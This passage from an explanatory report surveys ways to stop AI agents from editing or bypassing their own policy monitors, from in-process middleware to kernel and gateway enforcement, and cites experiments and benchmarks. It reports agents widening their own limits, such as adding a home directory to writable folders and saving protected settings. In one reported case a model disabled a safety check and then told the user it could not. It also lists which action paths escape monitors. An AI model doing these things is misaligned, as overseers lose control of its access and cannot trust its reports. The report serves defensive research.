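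The general proofs for *Tether* cover how policies combine and how the security state changes. They show, for instance, that the order of the policies does not affect the outcome and that a denied action leaves the security state unchanged. A policy's author can also state a requirement, such as no network access after reading a sensitive file, and prove that the policy satisfies it. One of the proved properties, "non-bypassability of required policies", concerns policies inside the evaluator and does not establish that every action reaches the monitor. *Tether* assumes this in its threat model, where the adversary may know the whole policy and generate any command but cannot bypass or alter the monitor or its rules.

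The step from system calls to abstract actions is also unproved. Sistla and colleagues call this mapping a "semantic contract" and say that their guarantees hold only relative to it. They checked it by fuzzing, which means running it on many generated inputs. Where the exact flow of data is unclear, *Tether* makes the stricter assumption, so if a script reads one file and then writes another, it treats the second as containing data from the first. The trusted base also includes the operating system kernel, the tracing code, the file-system layer, the network proxy, and Lean's proof kernel, compiler and runtime. Kernel exploits and sandbox escapes are out of scope.

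### How well Tether works when its assumptions hold

Sistla and colleagues tested *Tether* on recorded runs of coding agents from two benchmarks that pair ordinary programming tasks with harmful side tasks. They used 199 harmful and 218 harmless runs from MonitoringBenchHonest, and 145 harmful and 1,372 harmless runs from LinuxArena. They applied the same policy to every run and adjusted only the initial sensitivity labels for each task. On runs within its scope, *Tether* caught every attack. It wrongly blocked 2.3% of harmless runs on MonitoringBenchHonest and 5.0% on LinuxArena.

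The 100% is the detection rate for attacks that *Tether* can represent, not for all attacks in the benchmarks. A run counts as in scope only if *Tether* can trace all its actions. Some of the excluded runs involve databases or background services whose internal state it cannot follow, although it can detect such interactions and block them at the boundary. Others contain attacks that are harmful in meaning but break no rule about the flow of data. According to Sistla and colleagues, no formal monitor could stop those without also obstructing useful work. The result is still impressive for a single policy across so many tasks.

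Sistla and colleagues grant that a monitor built on a language model can judge an agent's broader intent, which may be necessary for catching the excluded attacks. They object that its verdicts are probabilistic and that planted instructions can influence them. Shang and colleagues' trained evaluator, for example, let about 8% of attacks succeed and blocked 6 to 7.5% of legitimate episodes. The two systems can't be ranked on these figures, because Shang and colleagues tested structured tool calls, while *Tether* handled shell commands and could set aside the attacks outside its scope.

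*Tether*'s design reduces how much an operator has to assume. File changes take effect only after approval, so an attempt to edit a policy file on the same machine should appear among the inferred actions. A rule could then deny the edit, provided the operator has included that rule and the tracing is intact.

### Microsoft's toolkit and its red-team figures

Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit is a commercial company's version of the same approach. The most relevant of its seven packages is the policy engine, which usually runs as middleware, code that an agent framework runs between receiving a tool call and carrying it out, in the same process as the agent. The published time of under 0.1 milliseconds covers only evaluating the rules. Microsoft says this is the full overhead for one agent in one process, but that messages between agents on different machines take 5 to 50 milliseconds,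 mostly for cryptography and network travel.

The engine considers each action separately, so an agent whose policy allows it to read a database and post messages can post the customer list in a chat channel. Microsoft lists this example among the toolkit's limitations. FORGE could deny that message because it records what the message depends on.

Microsoft's *Agent Governance Toolkit*, the project's introductory page, reports that in red-team testing, agents that had only prompt instructions violated policy 26.67% of the time, compared with 0.00% for agents using the toolkit. Microsoft's *Benchmark* describes the test, which used 60 prompts in four groups of 15: direct requests for destructive actions, attempts to override the model's instructions, requests backed by false authority or invented emergencies, and legitimate requests to read data. A safe system should refuse all 45 requests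 in the first three groups. The baseline let 12 of them through (26.67%), and the toolkit let none through. Neither blocked any legitimate requests.

The baseline figure is weak evidence about real agents. According to the documentation, the baseline "simulates an LLM with a safety prompt", and its reported average response time of 0.02 milliseconds is far too short for a language model to write the refusals described. The 26.67% therefore seems to reflect the simulation's programming. Shang and colleagues' 13 to 15% for a real model with the policy in its prompt is better evidence, though it comes from different tasks.

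The toolkit's 0.00% is more credible but less surprising. The test policy permitted only read queries and file reads from one folder, and the 45 bad prompts asked for things outside those limits, so a deterministic evaluator with correct rules should refuse them all.

None of the four groups involves tampering. The prompts that try to override instructions target the model's behaviour, and no test case changes the policy file, replaces the evaluator or removes the middleware. The toolkit could therefore score 0.00% on this benchmark and still be easy to alter. The benchmark also does not cover a toolkit that starts without its policies.

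### The objection about the shared process

Zou and colleagues object to this arrangement because agents and the toolkit's policy engine share one process and therefore one trust boundary. As a result, they argue, nobody can audit or replace the security code independently of the application, and a compromise of one component can undermine assumptions that the others depend on. They add that checking a tool's arguments cannot control another program that the tool starts. They propose AgentKernel, a mandatory layer around the agent that also uses the operating system's kernel for enforcement. The paper lists its contributions as a diagnosis, an architecture, a security analysis and a comparison with other systems, so its case against the toolkit rests on design arguments rather than a demonstrated attack.

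Microsoft does not dispute the description. Its documentation calls the toolkit application-layer middleware and recommends using it with containers, network rules and access controls. But the container Microsoft recommends for high-security deployments holds both the agent and the middleware, so it does not answer Zou and colleagues' objection.

The toolkit can also run as a sidecar, a separate container next to the agent's own, which comes closer to answering the objection. Microsoft's FAQ for the project describes this option, and Help Net Security's *Microsoft releases open-source toolkit to govern autonomous AI agents* also lists it. When the policy engine runs in its own container, code in the agent's process cannot replace the engine's functions. Zou and colleagues are therefore right about the toolkit's in-process form, but their objection does not apply to every deployment.

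The sidecar intercepts tool calls but does not inspect network packets, so it protects the invoice agent's payments only if the agent has no other way to reach the bank. For an agent with two tools and no way to run code, the extra container adds little protection against the agent itself, and the in-process version is simpler to run. Once the agent can run its own programs, the company needs the separate container and must close every other route to the bank.

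## The case for refusing changes to limits inside the agent's software

An agent that cannot run code may still be able to change its own limits if one of its tools can edit the file that contains them. Hossain and Mahmud (2026) write in *What May an Agent Change About Itself?* (also titled *When the Agent Edits Its Own Limits*) that many harnesses include such a tool. They propose a light remedy that leaves the enforcement layer where it is and makes the tool refuse any change to a limit.

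### How an agent comes to edit its own limits

The harness Hossain and Mahmud studied keeps its configuration in one file, which covers the agent's tools, memory, schedules and message channels. One tool shows the agent which settings it may change. Another changes a setting, checks that the file is still valid and saves it. The change needs no confirmation from the user and applies from the next start. Every agent gets both tools by default, even one with no access to files or a shell, because the two researchers found that agents do worse when they cannot name a setting they are missing.

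The same file also holds the agent's limits. In the incident that prompted the study, a user asked an agent to create a file, but the agent had no permission to write in the user's home directory. It added the home directory to its list of writable folders and then wrote the file. This gave the agent lasting write access to the whole directory, although the user had asked for only one file.

The invoice agent would have the same weakness if the company gave it a tool for changing its own settings. It could use the tool to turn on a currency converter, which is harmless, or to raise the $500 limit.

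### Capability, scope and gate fields

Hossain and Mahmud sort the fields of the configuration file into three classes. Capability fields determine what the agent can do, for example which tools and schedules it has. Scope fields determine where it may act and who may reach it. Gate fields control the mechanism that enforces those limits. The agent may change capability fields when asked, but never scope or gate fields.

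The configuration tool enforces this rule with a check that the paper calls a containment floor. It protects six fields:

| Field | Class | What it controls | What the floor refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| `writeRoots` | Scope | Folders the agent's file tools may write to | Any change |
| `allowFrom` | Scope | Who may send the agent messages | Any change |
| `server.host` | Scope | The network address at which other programs can call the agent | Any change |
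| `server.tokenEnv` | Scope | Where the harness finds the token that authenticates callers | Any change |
| `policy.deny` | Gate | Commands the agent may not run | Any change |
| `untrusted.onMutate` | Gate | Whether the agent may write after reading untrusted content | Only the value "allow" |

For the first five fields, the floor refuses even changes that would make the limit stricter. The tool cannot always determine whether a new list or address is wider or narrower than the old one, so refusing every change is the safe choice. The refusal also applies to requests from the owner, who has to edit the file directly instead of asking the agent.

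The floor uses fixed comparisons rather than a classifier, so no argument in the conversation can change its result. It inspects the whole value of each write, because a protected field can be nested inside a larger block. The tool also accepts only settings on a list that developers maintain, so the agent can't change a new setting until a developer adds it. A developer could still add a new limit to that list and forget to add it to the floor. Hossain and Mahmud suggest recording each field's class in the file's schema and deriving both lists from the schema, but they have not built this.

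Some fields are hard to classify. A shell is a capability, but the agent can also use it to rewrite the configuration file. Under the paper's rule, a capability counts as scope if it gives the agent another route to a protected field, but the tested floor does not apply this rule to the shell. The invoice agent's $500 limit probably belongs with the gate fields because, like the list of forbidden commands, it is a restriction that someone else placed on the agent.

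The rule also applies to an agent that configures other agents. Such an agent could give them abilities, but it could not widen their access or lift the floor for itself. Hossain and Mahmud offer this as a design argument and did not run an experiment with several agents.

### What the models attempted and what the tool saved

The experiment used eighteen requests. In six indirect requests, the user asked for an outcome that was easiest to reach by changing a protected field. In one, the owner wanted to call the agent from a laptop on the same wifi. Another six requests directly asked for the change to a protected field. The last six were controls that asked for legitimate capability changes.

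Every request included permission for the agent to change its settings. In preliminary runs without that permission, the stronger model changed nothing, because the tool's description contained an instruction never to configure "on your own initiative". The results therefore apply to cases where the user has given permission, and they probably overstate how often an agent would widen its limits in general use.

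Hossain and Mahmud tested GPT-5.6 Luna, a frontier model from OpenAI, and Llama 3.2 3B, a small model run locally. The frontier model handled each request three times per run, with two runs for every condition except the one with both prompts, which had one. The small model handled each request once. The agent had only the two configuration tools, along with information about six others that it could enable.

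One of the six conditions had no protection. Three relied on a prohibition in the agent's instructions, which named the six fields, described the six forbidden effects, or did both. The last two used the floor, one with tool descriptions that did not mention it and the other with the product's own descriptions, which name the protected fields. For the four conditions without the floor, the researchers removed the refusal from the tool's code and confirmed that all six fields could then be saved.

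They counted attempted writes separately from saved ones. The table gives both for the frontier model:

| Condition | Indirect requests: attempted / saved | Direct requests: attempted / saved | Controls that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 8 / 8 of 36 | 17 / 17 of 36 | 21 of 36 |
| Prompt naming the fields | 10 / 10 of 36 | 0 / 0 of 36 | 19 of 36 |
| Prompt describing the effects | 0 / 0 of 36 | 19 / 19 of 36 | 19 of 36 |
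| Both prompts | 3 / 3 of 18 | 1 / 1 of 18 | 7 of 18 |
| Floor, neutral descriptions | 3 / 0 of 36 | 23 / 0 of 36 | 22 of 35 |
| Floor, product's descriptions | 0 / 0 of 35 | 25 / 0 of 36 | 20 of 32 |

Without protection, the frontier model saved a protected value on 25 of 72 requests, or 35%. The small model did so on 7 of 12. The frontier model changed the network address most often, in 10 of the 12 cases that targeted it. Five of those 10 changes came from the wifi request, which was run six times and never mentioned an address.

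The frontier model did not repeat the original incident in any of 24 passes, never saving a wider list of folders when asked for a file in the home directory. Hossain and Mahmud describe the behavior they observed as compliance rather than initiative. The user had allowed changes to the settings, and widening a limit was the quickest way to do what the user had asked.

With the floor, the two models together attempted a protected write in 65 of 167 cases and saved none. The authors acknowledge that the zero is unsurprising, since the code never saves a write it has refused. The 65 attempts are more informative because they show that the floor had something to block. The harness's own safety test, which exposed agents to six hostile web pages, also scored zero, but the model never tried a forbidden action in that test, so the check had nothing to block.

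The floor protected the file, but the frontier model attempted protected writes about as often with it as without it. Under neutral descriptions, the model did so in 26 of 72 cases with the floor and 25 of 72 without. The floor also did not noticeably interfere with legitimate changes. The control requests often failed, but about as often without the floor.

### Why each prohibition stopped only some requests

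The prompt that named the six fields stopped every direct request, where the user had used those names. It didn't help with indirect requests, where the model saved 10 protected values with the prompt and 8 without it. In one indirect request, the user asked the agent to use a token that a password manager had exported, and the model changed the protected token setting in all six passes.

By contrast, the prompt that described the effects stopped every indirect request but let 19 of 36 direct ones through, slightly more than the 17 that got through without a prompt. Testing either prompt with only the matching kind of request would have found no failures.

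Hossain and Mahmud conclude that a prohibition blocks requests that use its wording but misses requests for the same effect in other words. This is odd, because the model has to write the field's name in its tool call. Even when the prompt listed the names, so that the forbidden name appeared in both the instructions and the call, the model still made the call. The experiment establishes the pattern but does not explain what in the model produces it.

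With the prompts combined, the model still saved 4 protected values in 36 cases, compared with 12 without a prompt in the same run. In one of those four cases, it switched off the check on writes after untrusted content and then told the user that it could not do so. A written prohibition also seems to require a capable model, since the small model saved a protected value in 8 of 11 cases even when the prohibition named the fields.

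A check at the point of writing applies however the user words the request, because the model can get the result through this tool only by writing to one of the six fields, and the floor checks that write.

### How far the experiment can be trusted

The counts come from one harness and mostly from one model. Each type of request had only six wordings, and repeated passes of the same wording were not independent. The usual 95% interval for the 35% figure is 25% to 46%, but Hossain and Mahmud caution that the true uncertainty is larger and that their significance tests are only descriptive.

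A pilot in October 2026 tested two more models, running each request once. Without the floor, Claude Haiku 5.5 saved a protected value in 5 of 11 cases and Claude Sonnet 5.5 did so in 8 of 11. With the floor, Haiku attempted 7 protected writes in 12 cases and Sonnet attempted 8 in 12, and the floor blocked all of them. The samples are tiny, but they suggest that the behaviour is not limited to OpenAI's model.

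The paper also tests the floor for gaps. Of seventeen candidate writes submitted directly to the tool, including alternative spellings and nested values, the tool refused nine. The other eight went through, but none of them widened a limit according to the harness's own checks. The frontier model then received paraphrased requests, requests for nested changes, and follow-up messages that pressed it to get the same result with other settings. It saved a protected value in 31 of 51 cases without the floor and in none of 98 with it. The one serious gap was the shell, which the floor allows the model to enable. The model did so in all five valid passes of a request to stop denying the user's commands.

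A related test compared how agents performed with and without control of the switch between a read-only phase and one in which they can act. It used 24 tasks whose first step required only reading. The frontier model got 91.7% right with the switch and 100% without it, since its only mistakes were needless attempts to change phase. The small model did slightly worse without the switch, scoring 66.7% compared with 70.8%. However, an agent without the switch cannot complete any task that requires a write.

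### Compiled checks ahead of the editable policy

The containment floor protects settings against one tool. Fokou (2026), in *PARALLAX*, applies a similar refusal to every action an agent proposes. OpenParallax, his open-source implementation, runs the language model in a process that cannot execute anything. The model sends its proposed actions to a separate process, the engine, which checks them and carries them out.

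The engine's first check is a self-protection layer written into its compiled code. This layer runs before the engine consults the policy, a text file of rules that the operator can edit. No setting can switch the layer off, and the agent has no interface through which to change it. It has four levels of protection:

- The agent may neither read nor write the main configuration file, the audit log, the database, or a secret token that the engine uses to detect manipulated reviews.
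- It may read but not change four files called SOUL, IDENTITY, TOOLS and BOOT.
- A separate language model has to review any change to the files AGENTS and HEARTBEAT.
- Changes to MEMORY and USER have to pass at least a set of pattern rules and a trained classifier.

The levels exist because the agent has legitimate reasons to update some of these files, such as its memory. They apply to whole files, while the containment floor distinguishes between fields. OpenParallax therefore blocks the configuration file entirely, whereas Hossain and Mahmud's harness lets the agent change harmless settings.

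The order of the checks limits the damage from a bad policy. Fokou's sample policy has the reviewing model assess any change to the SOUL file, but the compiled layer would already have blocked the change, so the rule has no effect. An operator, or someone who had tampered with the policy, could add to the restrictions in the compiled code but could not relax them. Fokou also states that the layer protects the policy file, although the paper's list of protected files does not include it.

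Fokou assumed in the evaluation that an attacker already controls the model. The test program skipped the model and sent 280 harmful tool calls straight to the engine's checks. In the default configuration, the engine blocked 277 (98.9%) and none of 50 legitimate actions. The strictest configuration blocked all 280 but also 18 of the 50 legitimate actions. Both configurations blocked all 26 of the harmful calls that targeted the checks themselves.

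These figures are stronger evidence for the system as a whole than for its self-protection layer. The paper credits each blocked call to the policy, the classifiers, the reviewing model or a human, and gives no separate count for the compiled layer, so it is unclear whether that layer stopped anything the later checks would have missed. Before obtaining the reported results, Fokou also used the tests to find and close gaps in the default policy, including missing rules for the agent's internal files, so a fresh set of attacks would be a harder test.

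The claim that the agent cannot alter the engine is based on the system's design. No test case changes the compiled program, and the threat model excludes an attacker who can. Each time OpenParallax starts, it checks part of the claim by having the agent's process try several things that its sandbox should prevent, such as writing a file. If any attempt succeeds, the system won't run. Fokou accepts that the whole security model fails if someone corrupts the engine.

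### Administrator settings in Claude Code and Codex

Commercial coding agents also keep some settings out of reach of the people and projects that use them. Claude Code has separate settings for the user, the project and the local copy of a project. An organisation's administrator can install managed settings above these. Anthropic's *Managed settings* says that values at the lower levels cannot override a managed value, although for some security settings a stricter value at a lower level still applies.

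An administrator can use managed settings to forbid certain actions, turn off the mode that skips permission prompts, and make Claude Code ignore permission rules from the other levels. Unless the administrator uses the separate setting for ignoring those rules, a developer can still add entries to the list of permitted actions.

Claude Code also restricts a project's settings more than the user's own. According to Anthropic's *Permission modes*, the user's settings can make a session start in the mode that skips prompts, but a project's settings cannot. This matters because a project may come from a stranger. Rules that deny an action apply in every mode.

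OpenAI's *Managed configuration* describes a different distinction in Codex, between requirements, which users cannot override, and managed defaults, which users can change during a session but Codex restores at the next start. If a user's setting conflicts with a requirement, Codex switches to a compatible value and notifies the user. An administrator's command rules can forbid a command or require approval for it, but cannot permit one. Codex combines these rules with the user's and applies the most restrictive result.

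*Running Codex safely* describes OpenAI's own deployment of Codex. The rule that Codex must stay in its sandbox is a requirement, while a list of extra folders it may write to is in the ordinary configuration file. Hossain and Mahmud would call that list a scope field and would not let the agent change it.

Claude Code and Codex can both run without the administrator's rules when the settings are unavailable. Claude Code will not start if its managed settings file is malformed, but if the file is absent or the operating system denies access to it, sessions run without its rules. Codex can fetch requirements from OpenAI's servers, but if the fetch fails and no valid local copy exists, it continues without them. Continuing is a sensible way to keep developers working, but it means that a setting may not be in force even if nobody can override it.

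### When the agent has another way to write the file

Hossain and Mahmud say the main limit of their approach is that the floor controls only writes made through the configuration tool. An agent with a shell can rewrite the same file without using that tool. They advise operators who rely on the floor either to withhold the shell or to enforce the same rule when the harness loads the file, but they have not built the load-time check. That check would also need a way to recognise the owner's edits, since the owner and the agent would be changing the same file.

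OpenParallax covers more routes because the engine also checks shell commands, including which files they would write to. But Fokou notes that the engine does not examine the contents of a script that a command runs, so it can judge only the command itself.

Codex has a similar gap in its limits on reading files. An administrator can forbid it to read certain files, but OpenAI says that on Windows the rule covers only the direct file tools, not programs started from the shell.

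The coding agents also try to protect their own settings folders. Vaughan (2026) reports in *Codex CLI Permission Profiles* that Codex keeps its `.codex` folder read-only even inside a workspace where the agent may write. Claude Code normally asks before changing its equivalent folder, but Anthropic says Claude Code doesn't ask when the user has turned off permission prompts. That fits Li and colleagues' finding that Claude Code and Codex CLI could both write to their own settings files with prompts off.

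Managed settings are less exposed because they can be kept in a system directory, where the operating system can block ordinary user accounts from changing them. Anthropic warns that these settings apply only to Claude Code and that a developer with administrator rights on the machine can still edit them. An agent running under that developer's account may have the same rights.

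## The case for putting enforcement outside the agent's reach

A refusal built into the agent's software covers only the writes that pass through that software. The alternative is to keep the policy, evaluator and monitor where the agent has no permission to change them, whichever tool it uses. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* explains that such limits matter more over time because the damage a failure could do grows as agents get more access, even though training and safeguards have made failures less likely.

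Suppose the company gives the invoice agent a shell so it can convert suppliers' spreadsheets. The agent can then run any program its user account allows.

### What creates a boundary

Moving the monitor into a separate process protects its memory, so code in the harness can no longer monkey-patch it. But if both processes run under the same user account, the agent can still edit the policy file or shut the monitor down. On some systems, it can also attach a debugger to the monitor and change its memory.

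File ownership protects the policy file. If the monitor's account owns the file and its folder, and other accounts can only read them, an agent running under a different account cannot edit version 12 of the policy. The owner and any administrator can still edit it.

A read-only mount blocks every write to the folders it covers, even if a file's permissions are too loose. In *Permission Denied*, Davidovich, Amar and colleagues (2026) mounted twelve system folders read-only in Boundary-Bench, a test of coding agents under typical company restrictions. They left the harness's folder writable, so the mounts would not protect a policy stored there. A process with administrator rights could also make the protected folders writable again.

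In Boundary-Bench, the agent runs under an unprivileged account that cannot gain administrator rights, and under the strictest settings no program it starts can gain extra rights either. Its attempts to mount folders or change the firewall therefore fail. Administrators, anyone who can log in as the monitor's account, and an attacker who finds a kernel flaw can still tamper with the enforcement layer.

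The kernel, the core of the operating system, enforces all these measures, and a monitor can also run inside it. On Linux, a privileged process can use eBPF to load small programs into the running kernel and attach them to events such as opening a file or connecting to a network address. Every process depends on the kernel for these operations, so a check there applies to scripts and background programs as well as to the agent's tools. An administrator can remove the check, and a kernel flaw could let the agent do the same.

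A virtual machine has its own kernel, separate from the host computer's. If the enforcement layer is on the host, even an agent that becomes administrator inside the virtual machine cannot edit it. The host's administrators and a cloud provider that owns the host can still edit it, and a flaw in the virtualisation software could break the separation. Anthropic's *sandbox environments* lists options for Claude Code that range from a sandbox around each command to a separate virtual machine. In *How we contain Claude across products*, a note on Anthropic's article, Willison (2026) reports that Claude.ai uses gVisor, which handles a container's system calls itself instead of passing them straight to the host's kernel.

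A remote gateway runs on a separate machine and shares only a network connection with the agent. For the invoice agent, the gateway would hold the policy, the evaluator and the bank credentials. The gateway's administrators, hosting company and software suppliers could still alter the enforcement layer, as could anyone allowed to publish a new policy. The separation fails if the agent's machine stores a login belonging to any of them. NVIDIA's *Four Ways to Deploy More Secure AI Agents* recommends keeping secrets in a dedicated manager outside the agent's environment and blocking outgoing connections by default with controls the agent cannot reach.

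### What coding agents lack inside

Li and colleagues compared coding agents with operating systems to find out which of these protections agents have of their own. They took 116 mechanisms from operating-system textbooks and looked for a counterpart to each. They found an equivalent for 11 and nothing for 65. Another 26 existed in agents but relied on the model's cooperation or on an incomplete check, and the remaining 14 worked differently from the original. Only four of the 11 equivalents are protections, and all four act at the boundary between the agent and its host.

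Most of these verdicts come from reading documentation and reasoning about the design, and 84 have no other support. Li and colleagues tested 25 mechanisms in thirteen experiments on Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI. Sixteen results agreed with the analysis and seven made it more precise. In the other two, a mechanism the analysis had called missing existed in a weak form. The experiments used a single model and ran without a person at the keyboard, so they provide little evidence about how well approval prompts work.

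In the experiments, each check covered only one tool, not the whole process, so protection depended on which tool the agent used. A restriction on the agent's account avoids this problem because every process the agent starts inherits it.

Li and colleagues also graded existing defences against Anderson's three requirements. They gave every defence that runs outside the model full credit for being tamper-proof, but a defence can run outside the model and still be within the agent's reach. FORGE, for example, got full credit, although other code in the agent's process could replace the wrapper that sends it requests.

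### ActPlane's kernel rules

*ActPlane* describes a system that puts the evaluator and the monitor in the Linux kernel. Before the agent starts, a privileged process loads the checking program and a set of higher-authority rules, and the agent can't write to either. While running, the agent can add its own rules, for instance to confine a sub-agent to one folder, but these can only add restrictions.

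A rule names a source, an operation and an effect. The source can be a program, a file or a network address. The effect can be to block the operation, kill the process responsible, or just notify the agent. The kernel labels the source and passes the label on to whatever the source may have influenced.

For the invoice agent, a rule could label the supplier register and block any process with that label from connecting to an outside address. If the agent copied the register and a script then read the copy, the script would have the label too, and the kernel would block its connection. Rules can also depend on the order of events. One rule from a real software project stops any attempt to commit code unless the tests have passed since the last edit.

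ActPlane groups processes into domains, and each domain can have child domains. The policy of a domain *D* is:

policy(*D*) = policy(parent(*D*)) + local(*D*)

The domain keeps all its parent's rules and can only add to them. When an agent submits a new rule, a checker in the kernel rejects it if it would remove an inherited rule or label or change an inherited rule's effect. The checker also prevents the agent from exempting itself from a rule. If a higher-authority rule blocks network access unless a process has the label "reviewed", the agent cannot give itself that label, even though doing so would only add a label.

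The paper's trusted computing base includes the kernel engine and the higher-authority rules but not the compiler. This seems to understate what must be trusted, since the compiler translates the higher-authority rules as well as the agent's own. Someone who altered the compiler, or changed the rule file before it was loaded, could weaken the whole policy. ActPlane gives higher authority to any rule loaded before the run starts, whoever wrote it.

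The threat model excludes a compromised kernel, the contents of files, an attacker who has gained the right to load eBPF programs, and side channels, which leak information through indirect signs such as timing. A rule that names a program does not cover a different program with the same effect, although rules about files and connections may still catch it. None of the paper's five research questions covers attempts to weaken inherited rules, so the guarantee that such rules cannot be weakened rests on the design.

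### What ActPlane stopped, and at what cost

The main experiment used 38 rules from the instruction files of 15 software projects. For each rule, a coding agent generated two sessions that obeyed it and three that broke it, one through a direct tool call, one through a script, and one through a file that looked harmless. The researchers replayed these sessions and let the agent continue for a few steps. They counted a violation as resolved if the control reacted and the agent then complied.

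ActPlane resolved 86 of the 114 violations, while the four alternatives resolved between 27 and 44. It resolved 2.0 to 2.3 times as many as the three alternatives that check tool calls, and 3.2 times as many as its own kernel engine without explanatory messages.

Without the messages, ActPlane's engine detected almost as many violations (75.4%, compared with 77.2%). But the agent got only a generic error, and it complied after 31.4% of detections, down from 97.7% with the messages. The detection rate is therefore a better measure than the compliance rate of how much kernel placement contributes. The methods that check tool calls detected only 34 to 40% of violations, and almost none of those hidden in harmless-looking files. ActPlane also intervened wrongly in 18 of the 76 compliant sessions, in 17 of them because a model had translated the rule too broadly.

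A second experiment used 361 workplace and personal-assistant tasks. A model wrote ActPlane's rules from the task descriptions alone, before the agent started. Without ActPlane, the agent behaved unsafely in 106 tasks, and ActPlane stopped 78 of these (74%). It also intervened in 16% of the tasks that the agent had completed safely without it, which would be a considerable nuisance for a company whose agent mostly behaves well.

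ActPlane slowed a replayed agent session by 1.9% and a compilation of the Linux kernel by up to 8.4%, in both cases with no rule firing. *ContractWarden* (Cui, Gu and colleagues, 2026) measured a much greater slowdown on workloads that mainly open and read files, at 33 to 61% in a virtual machine and 137 to 179% on a physical one. The two sets of results are compatible, because in ActPlane's own measurements opening a file took 0.58 microseconds without the system and 13.4 microseconds with 100 rules loaded. The added delay is negligible for an agent that spends seconds waiting for each model reply, but noticeable in a program that opens a million files.

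Cui and colleagues compared ActPlane with their own kernel monitor, ContractWarden, which slowed the same workloads by 12 to 13% and 36 to 62%. ContractWarden does less but has stricter controls on who sets the policy. For each listed file, a model may propose whether the agent can use it freely, not at all, or only if it sends nothing over the network afterwards. A person then confirms every choice. The system creates the agent's process but blocks it from running while a privileged service checks the choices, installs them in the kernel and reads them back. If any step fails, the process stays blocked, so the agent cannot start with a missing policy.

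ContractWarden trusts the kernel, the privileged service and the person's final answer, though Cui and colleagues do not claim that the person will choose well. It does not protect files missing from the list. The system passed all 570 runs of 19 security tests, which covered only the operations it supports.

### Which actions reach the check

Where a monitor runs also determines which actions it can check. Toyoda, Leung and Bhuvaneswari (2026), in *guardscope*, identified 15 paths by which a model's decision can take effect and eight designs for placing a control, then worked out which paths each design would check. The counts below leave out paths whose result depends on how the operator has connected the system.

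| Placement | Paths checked, of 15 | Information available to the control |
|---|---|---|
| No control | 0 | None |
| Gateway for tool servers reached over HTTP | 1 | Full content of the calls it forwards |
| The same gateway, with direct network access blocked | 1 | Full content of the calls it forwards |
| The same, with local tool servers also behind the gateway | 3 | Full content of the calls it forwards |
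| The harness's own permission checks | 5 | Tool name, arguments and session |
| The harness's checks and a gateway | 5 | Tool name, arguments and session, plus forwarded calls |
| Policy engine inside the agent's process | 5 | Argument values |
| Kernel | 13 | File paths, network addresses and process history |

Five paths escape every placement except the kernel, so no combination of the other placements covers them either. They are:

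- file and network operations that the harness performs directly
- requests to another program on the same machine, which acts on them or forwards them
- jobs handed to a scheduler or similar service
- background processes that outlive the tool call
- requests that a tool server sends back to the harness

A kernel control can check four of these paths, and whether it checks scheduled jobs depends on which events it monitors. The only path the kernel cannot observe at all is a tool whose effect stays in the harness's memory, and the harness's checks cover it.

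Most of the matrix is derived rather than measured. Toyoda and colleagues tested only four paths: tool calls over HTTP, calls to local tool servers, direct operations by the harness, and direct network connections. They replayed a fixed set of 15 actions along these paths, without a language model, and compared each control's log with a separate kernel sensor's record. The results matched the predictions for the kinds of action tested.

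Toyoda and colleagues also showed that a product can check far fewer actions than its position allows. When they ran ActPlane, it checked seven of the 15 actions and missed the other eight, including all seven tool calls, because it had no check on the channels those calls used. The figure of 13 paths is therefore an upper limit for kernel controls. They also note that a checked action may still get the wrong verdict.

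A remote gateway can still be a good choice for the invoice agent, even though it covers at most three of the 15 paths. Those paths cover everything an agent can do, while the company mainly wants to control payments. If only the gateway holds the bank credentials, every successful payment has to go through it, even if other paths remain open. An agent that edits files on a developer's computer has no comparable single point of control, so the kernel's wider coverage matters much more there.

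### What the restrictions cost in finished work

Davidovich and colleagues used Boundary-Bench to measure how operating-system restrictions affect an agent's work. They tested twelve combinations of model and harness on 89 programming and system tasks, with three attempts at each. The agents first ran as administrators without restrictions, then under an ordinary account. In the strictest setting, system folders were also read-only, and the agents could reach only 205 listed internet domains and their model provider.

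Under the strictest setting, success rates fell by 7.1 to 18.3 percentage points and the average cost per task rose by 16.0% to 167.3% across every combination. Grok 4.5 had the smallest drop in success but the largest cost increase, while Claude Sonnet 5 had the largest drop in success and cost only 21.4% more.

Seven tasks had no solution that complied with the restrictions. On the other 82, the average success rate fell from 72.5% to 65.1%. Most of that loss came from the ordinary account, which alone reduced success to 66.9%. However, protecting an enforcement layer with file ownership and read-only mounts requires this restriction, because an agent with administrator rights can undo both. The agents rarely gave up early. They looked for another way to do the task, then ran out of time or produced a wrong solution.

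Success fell mainly on the 32 tasks whose published solutions no longer worked under the restrictions, from 70.3% to 54.5%. On the 50 tasks whose published solutions still worked, it fell from 73.8% to 71.8%, a drop that Davidovich and colleagues could not distinguish from noise. An operator can therefore estimate the drop in advance by running known solutions under the planned restrictions. The invoice agent's success rate would probably fall little, since reading mail, converting spreadsheets and requesting payments need neither administrator rights nor general internet access.

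Boundary-Bench measures the downsides of the restrictions, not how well they resist attack, but it does usefully check them before each run. A set of probes tries operations that the restrictions should block and others that they should permit. If a required probe fails, the system discards the run and starts again in a fresh environment.

### Events without their meaning

The main objection to kernel enforcement is that the kernel handles payments only as encrypted data, so no kernel rule can distinguish a $400 payment from a $4,800 one. Zou and colleagues accept this limit but still want the operating system as a final backstop.

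ActPlane's results support the objection. The 28 unsafe tasks it failed to stop involved harmful messages, harmful file contents, or changes inside a service that its checks did not cover. ActPlane also cannot enforce policies that require inspecting file contents or that concern only matters such as reasoning or style. Its developers found that these made up 38% and 17% of the policies in the instruction files of 64 software projects.

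One answer is to reconstruct the meaning from the events, as *Tether*, the monitor by Sistla and colleagues, does for shell commands.

System calls cannot show what the model remembers from a file it has read, so *Tether* also keeps a label *T* for everything in the agent's working context. When the agent reads a file *r* and later writes to a file *w*, the labels change as follows:

*T* := *T* ⊔ σ(*r*)

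σ(*w*) := σ(*w*) ⊔ *T*

After the agent has read a sensitive file, anything it writes from its own context counts as sensitive, even if the text is new. This prevents the agent from evading restrictions by retyping a secret, but it can also restrict harmless files. *Tether*'s labels also cannot show whether finance has approved an invoice.

For the invoice agent, it is simpler to divide the work between the gateway and the kernel. The gateway receives a structured payment request with the supplier and the amount, so it can apply version 12. The kernel enforces two rules that don't depend on payment details: the agent's account may not write to the enforcement software, and it may connect only to the gateway and a few other listed addresses. Toyoda and colleagues recommend a similar combination of harness checks for meaning and kernel checks for coverage.

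The gateway also has to look up each approval in the finance department's own system, where the agent's account has no write access, because a compromised harness could falsely report that finance had approved any invoice.

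## The case for signing policies and enforcement code

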